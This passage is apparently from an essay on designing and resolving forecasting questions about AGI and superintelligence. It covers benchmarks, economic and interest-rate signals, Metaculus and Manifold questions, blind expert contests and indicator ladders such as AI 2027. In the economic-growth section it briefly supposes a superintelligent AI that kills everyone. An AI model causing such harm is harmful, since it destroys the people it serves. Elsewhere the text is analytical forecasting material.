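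These freelance projects are closer to ordinary work than a mathematics problem is, and people judge the whole result. But a project that a client can hand to a stranger is unusually self-contained. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This evidence comes from one small employer, but it suggests that a high score on freelance projects wouldn't mean AI can replace staff.

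The index could not detect superintelligence, because an agent that matched the freelancer on every project would score 100%, the same as one that was vastly better.

### AI speeding up AI research

AI companies can measure how much their researchers use AI and how much more they produce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) grouped such measures into inputs (such as spending on AI agents relative to human labor), process (including how researchers see their use of AI), and outputs (such as lines of code and experiments). OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

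OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these measures. For example, suppose coding takes up 40% of the time a research project needs, and AI makes it ten times faster. Lines of code could increase tenfold, but the project would still take 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, so research would be only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast.

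The overall speed-up, which METR has tried to estimate for Anthropic, is a better measure. But it also rises when AI helps people do better research, not only when AI does the research itself. Outsiders can see it only if the company lets them.

### Revenue and computing power

Companies usually report annualized revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Todd puts the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026. Revenue is hard to fake for long, because customers have to keep paying, but it can rise because more offices adopt the same models. A company that used a superintelligent system only for its own research would earn no revenue from it directly.

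The computing power used to train a model is an input to progress. For language models, outsiders often estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of text fragments in the training data. A trillion parameters and 20 trillion fragments would come to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power predictive because they follow from the economics of hardware. But a company can spend a fortune training a disappointing model, and better algorithms can produce a stronger model with less computing power. Revenue and computing power can help check whether a forecast of rapid progress is plausible, but neither would show that superintelligence had arrived.

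### Economic growth

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using world output to settle whether AI's effects will come gradually or suddenly. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

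Suppose output grows by 3%, 3%, 10% and 30% in four successive years, then doubles in the fifth. Over the first four years, output grew by a factor of 1.03 × 1.03 × 1.10 × 1.30 ≈ 1.52, which is less than double, so the takeoff was fast, even though growth had been accelerating for two years. If the first four rates were instead 3%, 10%, 30% and 40%, the factor would be about 2.06 and the takeoff would be slow.

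The great strength of this test is that it doesn't require a definition of AGI or superintelligence. It measures how quickly the world changes, which is what people who argue about takeoff speeds mostly care about. It can give false positives, because output could also double in four years if the world were recovering from a catastrophic war. It could also miss superintelligence if a laboratory kept the system to itself, governments restricted its use, or it killed everyone before the output data were published. If output never doubles within a year, the question may stay open forever. Todd observes that AI has so far had no large effect on GDP or employment, which is compatible with either kind of takeoff.

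### Interest rates

Waiting for growth may take decades, but investors have reason to anticipate it. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, show whether markets expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. In both cases lenders would demand a higher return. A simple version of the standard formula is

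*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption, *γ* is how fast extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 20%, it would be 21%. Chow and his coauthors also found that countries where people expect faster growth tend to have higher real rates. Since rates were nowhere near such levels, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

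The signal is much weaker if investors are unsure. Suppose they see a 10% chance that they will be dead, or too rich to care about the payment, by the time a 30-year bond pays out. The bond then loses about 10% of its value, which raises its yearly yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. Even a 50% chance adds only 2.3 points. Real yields on ten-year US government bonds rose by more than that between 2021 and late 2023, from about −1% to above 2%, largely because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of transformative AI, but poor evidence that they think it unlikely.

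Another objection is that workers who expected AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push interest rates down. Investors might also be wrong, and someone who recognized their mistake would have little reason to trade on it if the profits came only after the world had ended. Defenders of the approach reply that she could profit earlier, once other investors changed their minds, but that depends on them doing so in time. Even if these objections fail, a question about interest rates settles only what investors expect, not what will happen.

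### Why the benchmark question settles first

Question writers like benchmarks because the answer comes quickly and is hard to dispute. These properties also make the tasks easy to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check each attempt immediately, as in mathematics and coding, and less well when success is hard to define or takes years to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Question writers who choose tasks that are easy to mark therefore tend to choose the ones AI will master first.

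The claim behind the question usually also covers judgment, reliability, knowledge of a particular workplace and permission to act, which the benchmark leaves out. This is why FrontierMath Tier 4 could saturate years before forecasters expected while Epoch AI still found no model that met its standard for employees. The writer needs different tasks to measure a broader claim. A higher threshold would not have helped much, because scores on the tier went from 38% to 97.6% within months, and a question about 95% would have resolved almost as early as one about 60%.

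### A proxy for the two-year claim

The laboratory version of "Once AI can do AI research, superintelligence will follow within two years" needs one measurement for the start of the period and another for its end. Growth statistics are too slow for a two-year window, and an unreleased system might not affect them. Time horizons and the Remote Labor Index stop working above human level, so they can't be used to tell when superintelligence has arrived.

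The best candidate for a proxy is the percentage of blind contests that an AI system wins against a team of leading human experts. Both sides get the same new task, deadline and budget, and the experts may not use AI. Judges choose the better result without knowing which side produced it.

To mark the start, the tasks would be AI research projects, and the AI would have to win more than half of them. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone uses much the same comparison.

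For the end, contests can put a number on "greatly". The AI Futures Project requires a superintelligence to lead the best humans by twice the margin by which they lead the median professional. Contest results can be converted into chess-style ratings, where doubling the gap between two players squares the stronger player's odds of winning. If the best experts beat median professionals nine times out of ten, their odds are 9 to 1. The AI would then need odds of 81 to 1 against the best experts, which means winning about 98.8% of contests. In 250 contests, an AI at that level would lose about three and one that won 95% of the time would lose about twelve, so 250 contests in each field would usually be enough to tell them apart.

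An AI could win these contests without being superintelligent. Judges might reward polished writing over sound ideas, and short tasks would favor a system that works fast but can't sustain a project. Organizers could reduce both risks by using projects that last months and have results that people can test in practice, such as a design that someone then builds. Such contests would be expensive, and nobody has yet run them across virtually all cognitive fields.

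The other failure is harder to prevent. A company with a superintelligent system might never enter it in the contests, particularly if it wanted to keep the system secret. The claim would then come true without changing the contest results, unless outside evaluators could test unreleased models inside the company.

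## Writing the rules by which a question is settled

Once the writer has an event and a measure, the remaining work is closer to drafting a contract than to forecasting. Whoever applies the rules should reach the same answer, possibly years later and after somebody has lost money or face over it. The drafting can go in this order:

1. Threshold. Set it where informed people are least sure. If everyone would say 99%, the answer will teach nobody anything.
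2. Date. Besides the last day, give the time zone, and say whether the event itself, its announcement or its confirmation has to come by then.
3. Source. Name it down to the page and column. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) specifies one column of one leaderboard, to be read after the organizers announce the winners.
4. Edge cases. On Manifold, a user who offered a bet on whether at least three people would hold an anti-AI hunger strike in 2026 later had to add that all three must join the same strike.
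5. Fallback. Say who or what decides if the source fails. The creator of another Manifold market, on whether an AI would out-forecast the Metaculus community before 2026, promised to settle it at his own credence if nobody published a result. This avoids annulment, but traders then have to guess what one man will believe.
6. Annulment. List the circumstances that lead to it.
7. Trial run. Invent a dozen outcomes, including awkward ones, and have two people settle each of them separately. Wherever they disagree, the text needs work.

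The annulment rule can change the forecast. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a laboratory builds a certain system by the deadline, and a 50% chance that it keeps the system secret if it does. If secrecy leads to annulment, out of 100 possible futures 15 resolve yes, 70 resolve no and 15 don't count, so the forecast should be 15/85, or about 18%. If secrecy leads to a no, the forecast should be 15%. A reader who goes by the headline would expect 30%, the chance that the system is built.

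### Six ways to fail

In 2019 a group that had been writing AI questions for Metaculus released a database of 76 of them. They had found that most earlier public attempts, and many of their own, went wrong in one of six ways:

- Ambiguity. A term has several meanings. "AGI" is the obvious example, and "hardcoded knowledge" is another.
- Underspecification. The rules omit a possible outcome. Suppose a question resolves yes if a journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. An article then finds this for business meetings but not for most other speech, and the rules give no answer.
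- Spurious resolution. An event fits the wording but not the intention. "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" could have resolved yes if the US government had taken over General Motors to rescue car manufacturing, because GM had a division researching self-driving cars.
- Trivial pathways. The answer depends mostly on something uninteresting. Few people were trying to build a superhuman player of the game Angry Birds, so a question about when one would arrive was really about whether anyone with money would bother.
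- Failed parameter tuning. The number is in the wrong place. Machines might be able to do 99.999% of jobs long before they can do 100%, because of some oddity like underwater basket weaving.
- Bad incentives. On "Will the world end in 2024?", forecasters do best by entering the lowest probability allowed, since nobody will be around to reward a correct yes. A proper scoring rule doesn't help if the score never arrives.

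Fixing one flaw in a question can introduce another. One question in the database asked whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a set of high-school mathematics problems by 2021. The question could have resolved as no simply because nobody had tried, so its writers let a council of experts resolve it as yes if they were 95% sure that a competent laboratory could do it. This removes the first flaw but makes the answer depend on the council's judgment.

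Writing such rules for every question is slow, and different writers define the same terms differently. Parallel's *The AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019) was meant to give them shared definitions. A writer tags a question with a version number, such as ai-dict-v1.0.4, and every listed term in the question then takes its definition from that version. The editors can improve a definition without changing any open question, which would have protected a question about "superintelligence" from the White House's redefinition. But a shared standard saves work only if many people use it and somebody maintains it. The dictionary's latest release is 0.3.0, so the versions cited in its own sample questions never came out.

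### The weak AGI question

Metaculus has run two questions about the arrival of AGI since 2020, and people often cite the forecasts without the rules. The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single unified system that passes four tests. The original text, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), describes all four as easy for a typical college-educated person. "Unified" means that the system could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem, so four specialized programs joined together would not qualify.

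The first test is a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which judges chatted by text with people and programs. No program ever won the silver medal, and the contest lapsed after 2019, so nobody maintains the standard. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges who had five-minute conversations with GPT-4.5 and a person took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Someone would have to rule on whether their test was of the right type.

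The second is a score of 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" refers to. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on one such set, Winogrande, in 2023. Developers then largely moved on to harder tests. Today's general models would probably pass, but companies have little reason to publish the result.

The third comes from the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam. The system has to reach the 75th percentile, which was a score of 600 in 2016. This part of the clause has become easy to meet, and GPT-4 scored 700 in 2023. But the training data must also include fewer than ten SAT exams, which was a sensible precaution against memorization in 2020. That limit is now nearly impossible to satisfy or check, because models learn from much of the public internet, where old exams are easy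 to find, and developers don't publish full lists of their training data.

The last test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s. The system must learn it from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. Forecasters answering a separate question, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (Anthony, 2017), expected an AI to become competent by about June 2019. Go-Explore, a specialized program from Uber, beat the game in late 2018 but used far more than 100 hours of play. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the Montezuma requirement kept the weak AGI question open after AI had already met the spirit of the question. Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so it could probably learn this one too. Someone would still have to run the test and decide whether a model that has read walkthroughs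 of the game counts as learning it.

Such details seem to be holding the forecasts in place. In October 2025, the Metaculus median was October 17, 2027. It was June 23, 2028, around the middle of 2026, and September 3, 2027, in the second half of that year. After a year of rapid progress, the date was only about six weeks earlier. When a user opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was October 18, 2025. That day passed with the Metaculus question still open.

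### The stronger question

The other question also has four tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy for bettors, gives them in full:

- a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine;
- assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people;
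- at least 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a large set of exam questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled;
- at least 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

The exam clause shows how errors in a benchmark carry over into a question that relies on it. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of the exam questions contain mistakes, and found mistakes in 57% of the virology questions they checked, so an excellent virologist might have scored below 75%. The every-subject requirement no longer appears in the copy of the question saved in February 2026 on Longterm Wiki's page *Metaculus Question*. The change may have improved the question, but forecasts from before and after it are about different events.

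The robotics clause has held up better because language models can't pass it by producing text alone. A judge must still decide what "satisfactorily" assembled means and which kits are equivalent. The question now links to an archived copy of the publisher's assembly guides in case the original disappears.

Any of three things can settle the question: a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the author and two AI experts he chooses. Because a statement is enough, a company could settle the question with an announcement. Brockman's "we're there" wouldn't be enough, since he didn't mention the criteria, but a press release saying the system met all four might be. The official resolution date is the day the developer first described the system in public, even if the judges take months to agree.

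Between October 2025 and the second half of 2026, the median for this question moved two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 to November 8, 2030. The median for the weak question moved by six weeks in roughly the same period. Part of the difference may come from who was forecasting, but it is what one would expect if progress in AI is bringing the hard tasks closer while the weak question is held up by its requirement that a system play an Atari game.

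Both questions are conjunctions, so each resolves only when the last of its clauses comes true. Suppose four clauses are independent and each has a 50% chance of coming true by 2030. The chance that all four do is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The conjunction doesn't reach a 50% chance until each clause reaches 84%. Real clauses are correlated because a better model helps with all of them, so the conjunction reaches 50% sooner than this. But even with perfect correlation, it can't be more likely than its least likely clause.

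A writer who keeps several conditions therefore has to say how the question resolves if only some of them are met. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes predictions in the annual *State of AI Report* and grades them himself a year later. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that he holds each prediction to all of its conditions, not just the easiest. Of the previous year's ten, he counted two as right, three as wrong and five as partly right, but a Brier score for yes-or-no questions can't grade a prediction as partly right. The last of his nine new predictions is "AGI 2027", with no definition, so next autumn he will have to choose the conditions and grade them at the same time.

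### From weak AGI to superintelligence

Two further Metaculus questions, like the two-year claim, are about the speed of the transition. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) covers the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI, meaning one that can match the best humans at any task, including physical ones, or build machines that can. *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Barnett) covers the time from weak AGI to a "superintelligent oracle", which only has to answer questions.

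| Median forecast | Late 2024 | October 2025 | Second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI to superintelligent AI | 42.2 months | 32.6 months | 28.1 months |
| Weak AGI to superintelligent oracle | 19.7 months | 22.4 months | – |

The 28.1 months are counted from the date an AI passes the weak AGI tests, so they don't directly answer the two-year claim. If no one tests an AI on *Montezuma's Revenge* until 2029, the measured interval could be a few weeks, or superintelligence could come first. The lowest answer on the scale is about a day. A short interval could therefore result from an explosive takeoff or from a delay in running the Atari test, and the question doesn't distinguish between the two.

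The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Adding 28.1 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the stronger AGI question. Taken at face value, forecasters expect a machine that beats the best humans at everything to arrive before one that can assemble a model car. But medians can't strictly be added, and only 357 people answered the interval question, against about 1,900 for the stronger AGI question. Some forecasters are probably also answering the question's title and ignoring its rules. The interval forecasts vary widely, with the middle half running from 8 months to almost 10 years.

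### Eight out of ten, and two out of three

If a question requires every condition to be met, the slowest one determines when it resolves. A writer can avoid this by requiring only most of them. Marcus and Brundage did this in a bet on what AI will be able to do at the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

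Requiring AI to complete eight of the ten tasks, rather than all ten, makes a large difference. If AI had an independent 80% chance at each task, it would have a 68% chance of completing at least eight but only an 11% chance of completing all ten. The lower threshold also prevents one badly drafted task from blocking the whole bet.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the number, though. Three of the ten are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Readers objected that very few humans can do any of these, and Forrester made the same complaint after Astra's release. An AI that did the other seven perfectly would still be one task short, so the eight-of-ten rule requires at least one achievement that hardly any human could match. This is a reasonable bet about very advanced AI, but Brundage could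 lose it even if AI that met most definitions of AGI were already on sale.

In 2002, Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet $10,000 each on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, with Kurzweil taking the yes side. Their rules spell out a single test. Three judges each interview the computer and three humans by text, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three humans.

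Barnett later wrote a Turing test for Metaculus that the creator of Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?* considers even stricter. The judges need PhD-level expertise in AI, and the human participants need it in a scientific or technical field. However, the pass mark is lower, because half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. Which version is harder to pass depends on whether expert judges or a higher pass mark would do more to catch a machine. Both require someone to organize hours of interviews with the best available model, and no score that companies already publish can resolve either question.

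### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. Forecasters have since treated solving one as a marker of exceptional ability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them, and events in 2026 tested how precise nearly every word of that question was.

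OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, which an unreleased model found and Astra checked, came in September. On October 26 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, which is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The other half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. That was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The Riemann hypothesis was settled in November, also with AI.

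| Will this happen by December 31, 2026? | Answer |
|---|---|
| AI produces a computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize Problem | Yes, in September |
| AI solves or substantially assists in solving one | Yes, in September if a checked proof is enough; later if mathematicians must accept it first |
| A model on public sale solves the Navier–Stokes problem | No: the model was unreleased |
| AI solves the Yang–Mills problem | Not by late November, with the mass gap open |
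| AI solves one without relying on uncredited human work | Depends on a ruling for each proof |
| The Clay Institute awards a prize for an AI's solution | No: 2028 at the earliest |

The last row follows from the institute's rules. The institute considers a solution only after it has been published for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. A writer who picked the award as the most authoritative source would have built in a delay of at least two years. If the question closed in 2027, the answer would be no, even though AI had solved the problem by then.

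"Substantially assist" looks like the weakest part of the institute's wording, because it is unclear whether finding a forgotten lemma or checking a human's proof would count. The vagueness did little harm because AI contributed far more than the minimum, but it would have made the question hard to settle if AI had helped only a little. The writer of a question can't control how far the outcome will be from a vague threshold.

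The Yang–Mills result would be harder to classify on its own. As half a solution, it doesn't solve the problem, but if someone proves the mass gap in 2028, OpenAI's model will have assisted in solving it, and the question would need a rule on whether the assistance dates from 2026 or 2028. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who reviewed the proof, accepted it but wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relies on. This doesn't affect a question about assistance, but it could start a long argument about a question worded "AI alone".

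### When money depends on the wording

Bettors have a reason to exploit any vagueness in a question's rules. In 2025, Polymarket traders bet more than $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. In June he appeared at a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. After repeated challenges, the holders of the token that settles Polymarket's disputes voted for no. The rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting and didn't define a suit, so traders could dispute the answer even though everyone could see what he was wearing.

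AI markets have had smaller versions of the same problem. One Manifold user offered bets on what would happen in AI during 2026, including whether xAI would list on the stock market. SpaceX then merged with xAI. A trader asked whether a SpaceX listing would count, and the market's creator said yes. When SpaceX went public, the traders who had bet on an xAI listing won. A writer who had tested the question against a merger in the trial run would have settled this before anyone bet.

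A few words in a title can matter just as much. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of a disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI alignment researcher. The title originally said "by 2025", which could mean before 2025 began or before it ended. Manifold changed this to "by the end of 2025" on July 25, 2024, the day Google DeepMind announced that its systems had come one point short of gold. The first reading would have made the 2024 olympiad the last that counted, while the second also included the 2025 olympiad. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025.

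Traders sometimes refuse to bet on a market with a bad resolution rule. The creator of the weak AGI market said it would resolve yes if "industry experts" agreed, and one trader declined to bet because they considered such experts biased. Alexander complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) that prediction markets are constantly "gaming resolution criteria". The creator of the market on the year of AGI did better by telling people not to trade until they had asked enough clarifying questions.

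### Leaving the drafting to AI

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested whether language models could do most of this work. Their system, built at the forecasting company FutureSearch, works like this:

1. AI agents read 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and propose questions inspired by them.
2. Other agents search the web and turn each of the 14,073 proposals into a question with precise rules.
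3. Further agents check each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could settle it. Only questions with the top rating on all three survive.
4. After the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remain.
5. Once the deadlines have passed, three copies of an agent look up each answer, and a different model steps in if they disagree.

An expert then carefully settled 100 of the questions by hand. Three should have been annulled, but the system missed two of these. It also answered two other questions wrongly, making four errors in all. Because the sample was small, Bosse and colleagues added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when estimating the rates. This gave (3 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 3.9% for questions that need annulment and (4 + 1)/(100 + 2) = 4.9% for wrong answers.

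They compare the first figure with about 8% on Metaculus and conclude that their questions are at least as good. The sample is too small to be confident of that, since the 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%. The questions were also easier to keep free of flaws. They dealt mainly with government, markets, courts and diplomacy, and ran for under three months, which is too short for a condition like the Atari clause to become outdated. A separate group of expert forecasters rejected 12 of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, even though all of them had passed the automatic checks.

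For questions about superintelligence, the errors matter more than the averages. All three questions that deserved annulment depended on unavailable data. A US government shutdown had interrupted one source, and two others had never published the figures the questions relied on. The agents also struggled to establish that something had not happened when nobody would have reported it either way. Failing to find a news story is good evidence that the United States has not attacked Greenland, but poor evidence that no laboratory has an unreleased system of a certain ability. Still, checking an answer by hand took 13 minutes on average, so a platform could use AI for the drafting and leave the doubtful cases to people.

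### A draft for the two-year claim

The laboratory version of the claim, measured with blind contests, might become this question: "If an AI system passes the research test by December 31, 2030, will a company have a superintelligent system within 24 months?" The rules would be:

- Contest. An AI system without human help and three leading experts without AI spend one month on the same new task, with equal budgets. Three judges choose the better result blind.
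- Start. The 24 months begin on the day a company deposits with the organizers a copy of a system that goes on to win more than half of 250 contests in AI research.
- Threshold. The answer is yes if, within the 24 months, any company deposits a single system that goes on to lose no more than six of 250 contests in each of at least nine of ten listed fields.
- Source. METR publishes the results, no later than 18 months after the period ends.
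- Edge cases. Many copies of one model count as one system. The system may be unreleased. One system may pass both tests, in which case the answer is yes.
- Fallback. If METR can't run the contests, the UK AI Security Institute does. If neither can, three judges named in advance, with access to the companies' unreleased systems, decide.
- Annulment. The question closes unanswered if no system passes the first test by the end of 2030, or if neither the contests nor the judges can produce a result. Otherwise, the answer is no.

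The limit of six losses allows for bad luck. A system that wins 98.8% of contests in the long run, the rate implied by "greatly", would stay within the limit about 97% of the time. One that wins 95% would do so only about 3% of the time. Counting from the day of deposit prevents slow judging from using up the 24 months. Ten fields would take 7,500 months of expert work, or about $190 million at $300,000 a year per expert. That is a lot for a forecasting question, but a large AI company could afford it.

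The deposit is the weakest clause, because a company that wants to keep its system secret, or fears theft, won't hand over a copy. If another company had already started the clock, the question would resolve as no even though the claim was true. Paying companies to take part, or requiring them to by law, would help. Without that, a forecaster should give the question a lower probability than the claim, and a low forecast might mean she expects secrecy rather than slow progress.

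## Ordering intermediate milestones into a ladder of indicators

The draft question about the two-year claim might not settle until the middle of 2034. An AI system could pass the research test at the end of 2030, the 24 months would then run to the end of 2032, and METR would have another 18 months to publish the results. Until then, nobody could score a forecast on the question. An indicator ladder is a sequence of earlier events, called rungs, whose outcomes make the next rung and the final claim more or less likely. Forecasters can check each rung when its date comes and revise their view of the claim years before the question settles.

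The method comes from military intelligence, where analysts call it indications and warning. In the 1950s the United States set up a National Indications Center, whose staff kept lists of steps that the Soviet Union would probably take before starting a war, such as calling up reservists. Cynthia Grabo wrote the standard handbook on the method. The most useful steps to watch for are those that a country would rarely take unless it were preparing for war. In January 2022, four weeks before Russia's invasion, US officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies toward Ukraine. Armies often hold exercises near a border without going to war, but they have little reason to send large stocks of blood to an exercise, because red blood cells keep for only about six weeks.

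Grabo and her colleagues could study how earlier wars began, but nobody has watched an AI become superintelligent. The order of the rungs in an AI ladder therefore has to come from a theory of how that would happen.

### Building a ladder for the two-year claim

1. List the causal path. People who make the claim expect AI to speed up AI research, the faster research to produce systems that beat experts in other fields, and the lead of those systems to grow until they are superintelligent.
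2. Choose something observable for each stage.
3. Put the rungs in order and give each one a date.
4. Estimate the chance of each rung, assuming that AI has reached all the rungs before it.
5. Write down in advance what each rung would change. A forecaster can commit to a new probability, and a company or government can commit to an action. Otherwise it is tempting to decide afterwards that the rung never mattered.

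For the laboratory version, three rungs might look like this. The probabilities are only illustrative.

| Rung, counted from the day the 24 months begin | Chance, given the rungs before it |
|---|---|
| Within 8 months, outside evaluators estimate that a company is improving its models at least four times as fast as in 2024 and 2025 | 0.6 |
| Within 16 months, one AI system beats leading experts in more than half of its contests in at least nine of the ten fields | 0.5 |
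| Within 24 months, one system loses no more than six of 250 contests in at least nine fields, so the claim is true | 0.4 |

The chance that AI climbs the whole ladder on time is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. The chance rises to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 once AI reaches the first rung, and to 0.40 once it reaches the second.

A forecaster can check whether such numbers are consistent. Before the first date, she expects a 60% chance of moving to 0.20 and a 40% chance of moving to 0, which averages to 0.12, her current forecast. If the average were higher, she would expect to raise her forecast later, so she should raise it now.

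But a forecast of 0 after one missed rung is far too confident. Multiplying along the ladder gives the chance of this particular path, and AI could become superintelligent in time by another. The system that passed the research test might already be strong in most other fields, so that improving three times as fast is enough. Or the company might miss the second date and then make a breakthrough in the last eight months. Suppose the claim still has a 5% chance after AI misses the first rung, and a 10% chance after it reaches the first but misses the second. The total is then

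0.6 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17.

| What has happened so far | Chance of the claim, this path only | With other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 12% | 17% |
| AI reached the first rung | 20% | 25% |
| AI reached the first two rungs | 40% | 40% |
| AI reached the first but missed the second | 0% | 10% |
| AI missed the first | 0% | 5% |

Forecasters also err by multiplying unconditional probabilities. On this path, the chance from the start of reaching the second rung is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the chance of reaching the third is 0.12. Someone who estimated each rung separately from the start and then multiplied the results would get 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.12, or about 0.02, because she would count the difficulty of the early rungs again at every later one.

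In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. With a 50% chance of surviving each stage, his overall chance was about 2%. Trump won. That one surprise doesn't prove 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has already won the early primaries is stronger than he seemed the summer before, so the later stages should have had higher probabilities than the early ones. Yudkowsky calls failing to make this adjustment the multiple-stage fallacy.

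### *AI 2027* as a ladder

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its story contains spies, an arms race and two alternative endings, but it rests on four milestones, which AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines:

- Superhuman coder: matches the best human programmer at the coding that AI research needs, works faster, and costs so little that a company can run many copies.
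- Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human AI researcher at the whole job, with the same advantages in speed and cost.
- Superintelligent AI researcher: is vastly better than the best human AI researchers. Its lead over the superhuman AI researcher is twice the superhuman researcher's lead over an automated version of the median researcher at an AI company.
- Artificial superintelligence: is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

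For each gap between milestones, the forecast estimates how long people would need to get from one to the next without AI's help, and then how much AI would shorten that time. A gap that would take people three years takes about seven months if AI makes the work five times as fast. In the scenario, the first milestone comes in March 2027 and the last by the end of that year.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of events with the speed the scenario predicted, and estimates that events overall moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months instead of two, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. Its annualized revenue reached about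 $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, had risen from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with a prediction of 85%.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. It comes from averaging over categories such as revenue and computing power. The mean and median of the 15 individual predictions are higher, at 75% and 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The result for time horizons also depends on which trajectory is used for comparison. They were growing at 1.04 times the pace the forecasters had intended to publish, but 0.66 times the pace they did publish, because the published graph contained an error.

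By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Part of the rise may come from dropping old predictions from the grading, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where actual progress had been far behind the scenario. Todd points out that revenue has grown well ahead of it. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

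The story's events have matched reality less consistently than its numerical predictions. The AI Futures Project considers its chapter on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. In the chapter on mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power, but the group found no sign that this had happened.

The authors have also changed the ladder. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the superhuman coder with the slightly weaker Automated Coder and predicted that full automation of coding would come three to five years later than their earlier model had. In August 2026 they gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

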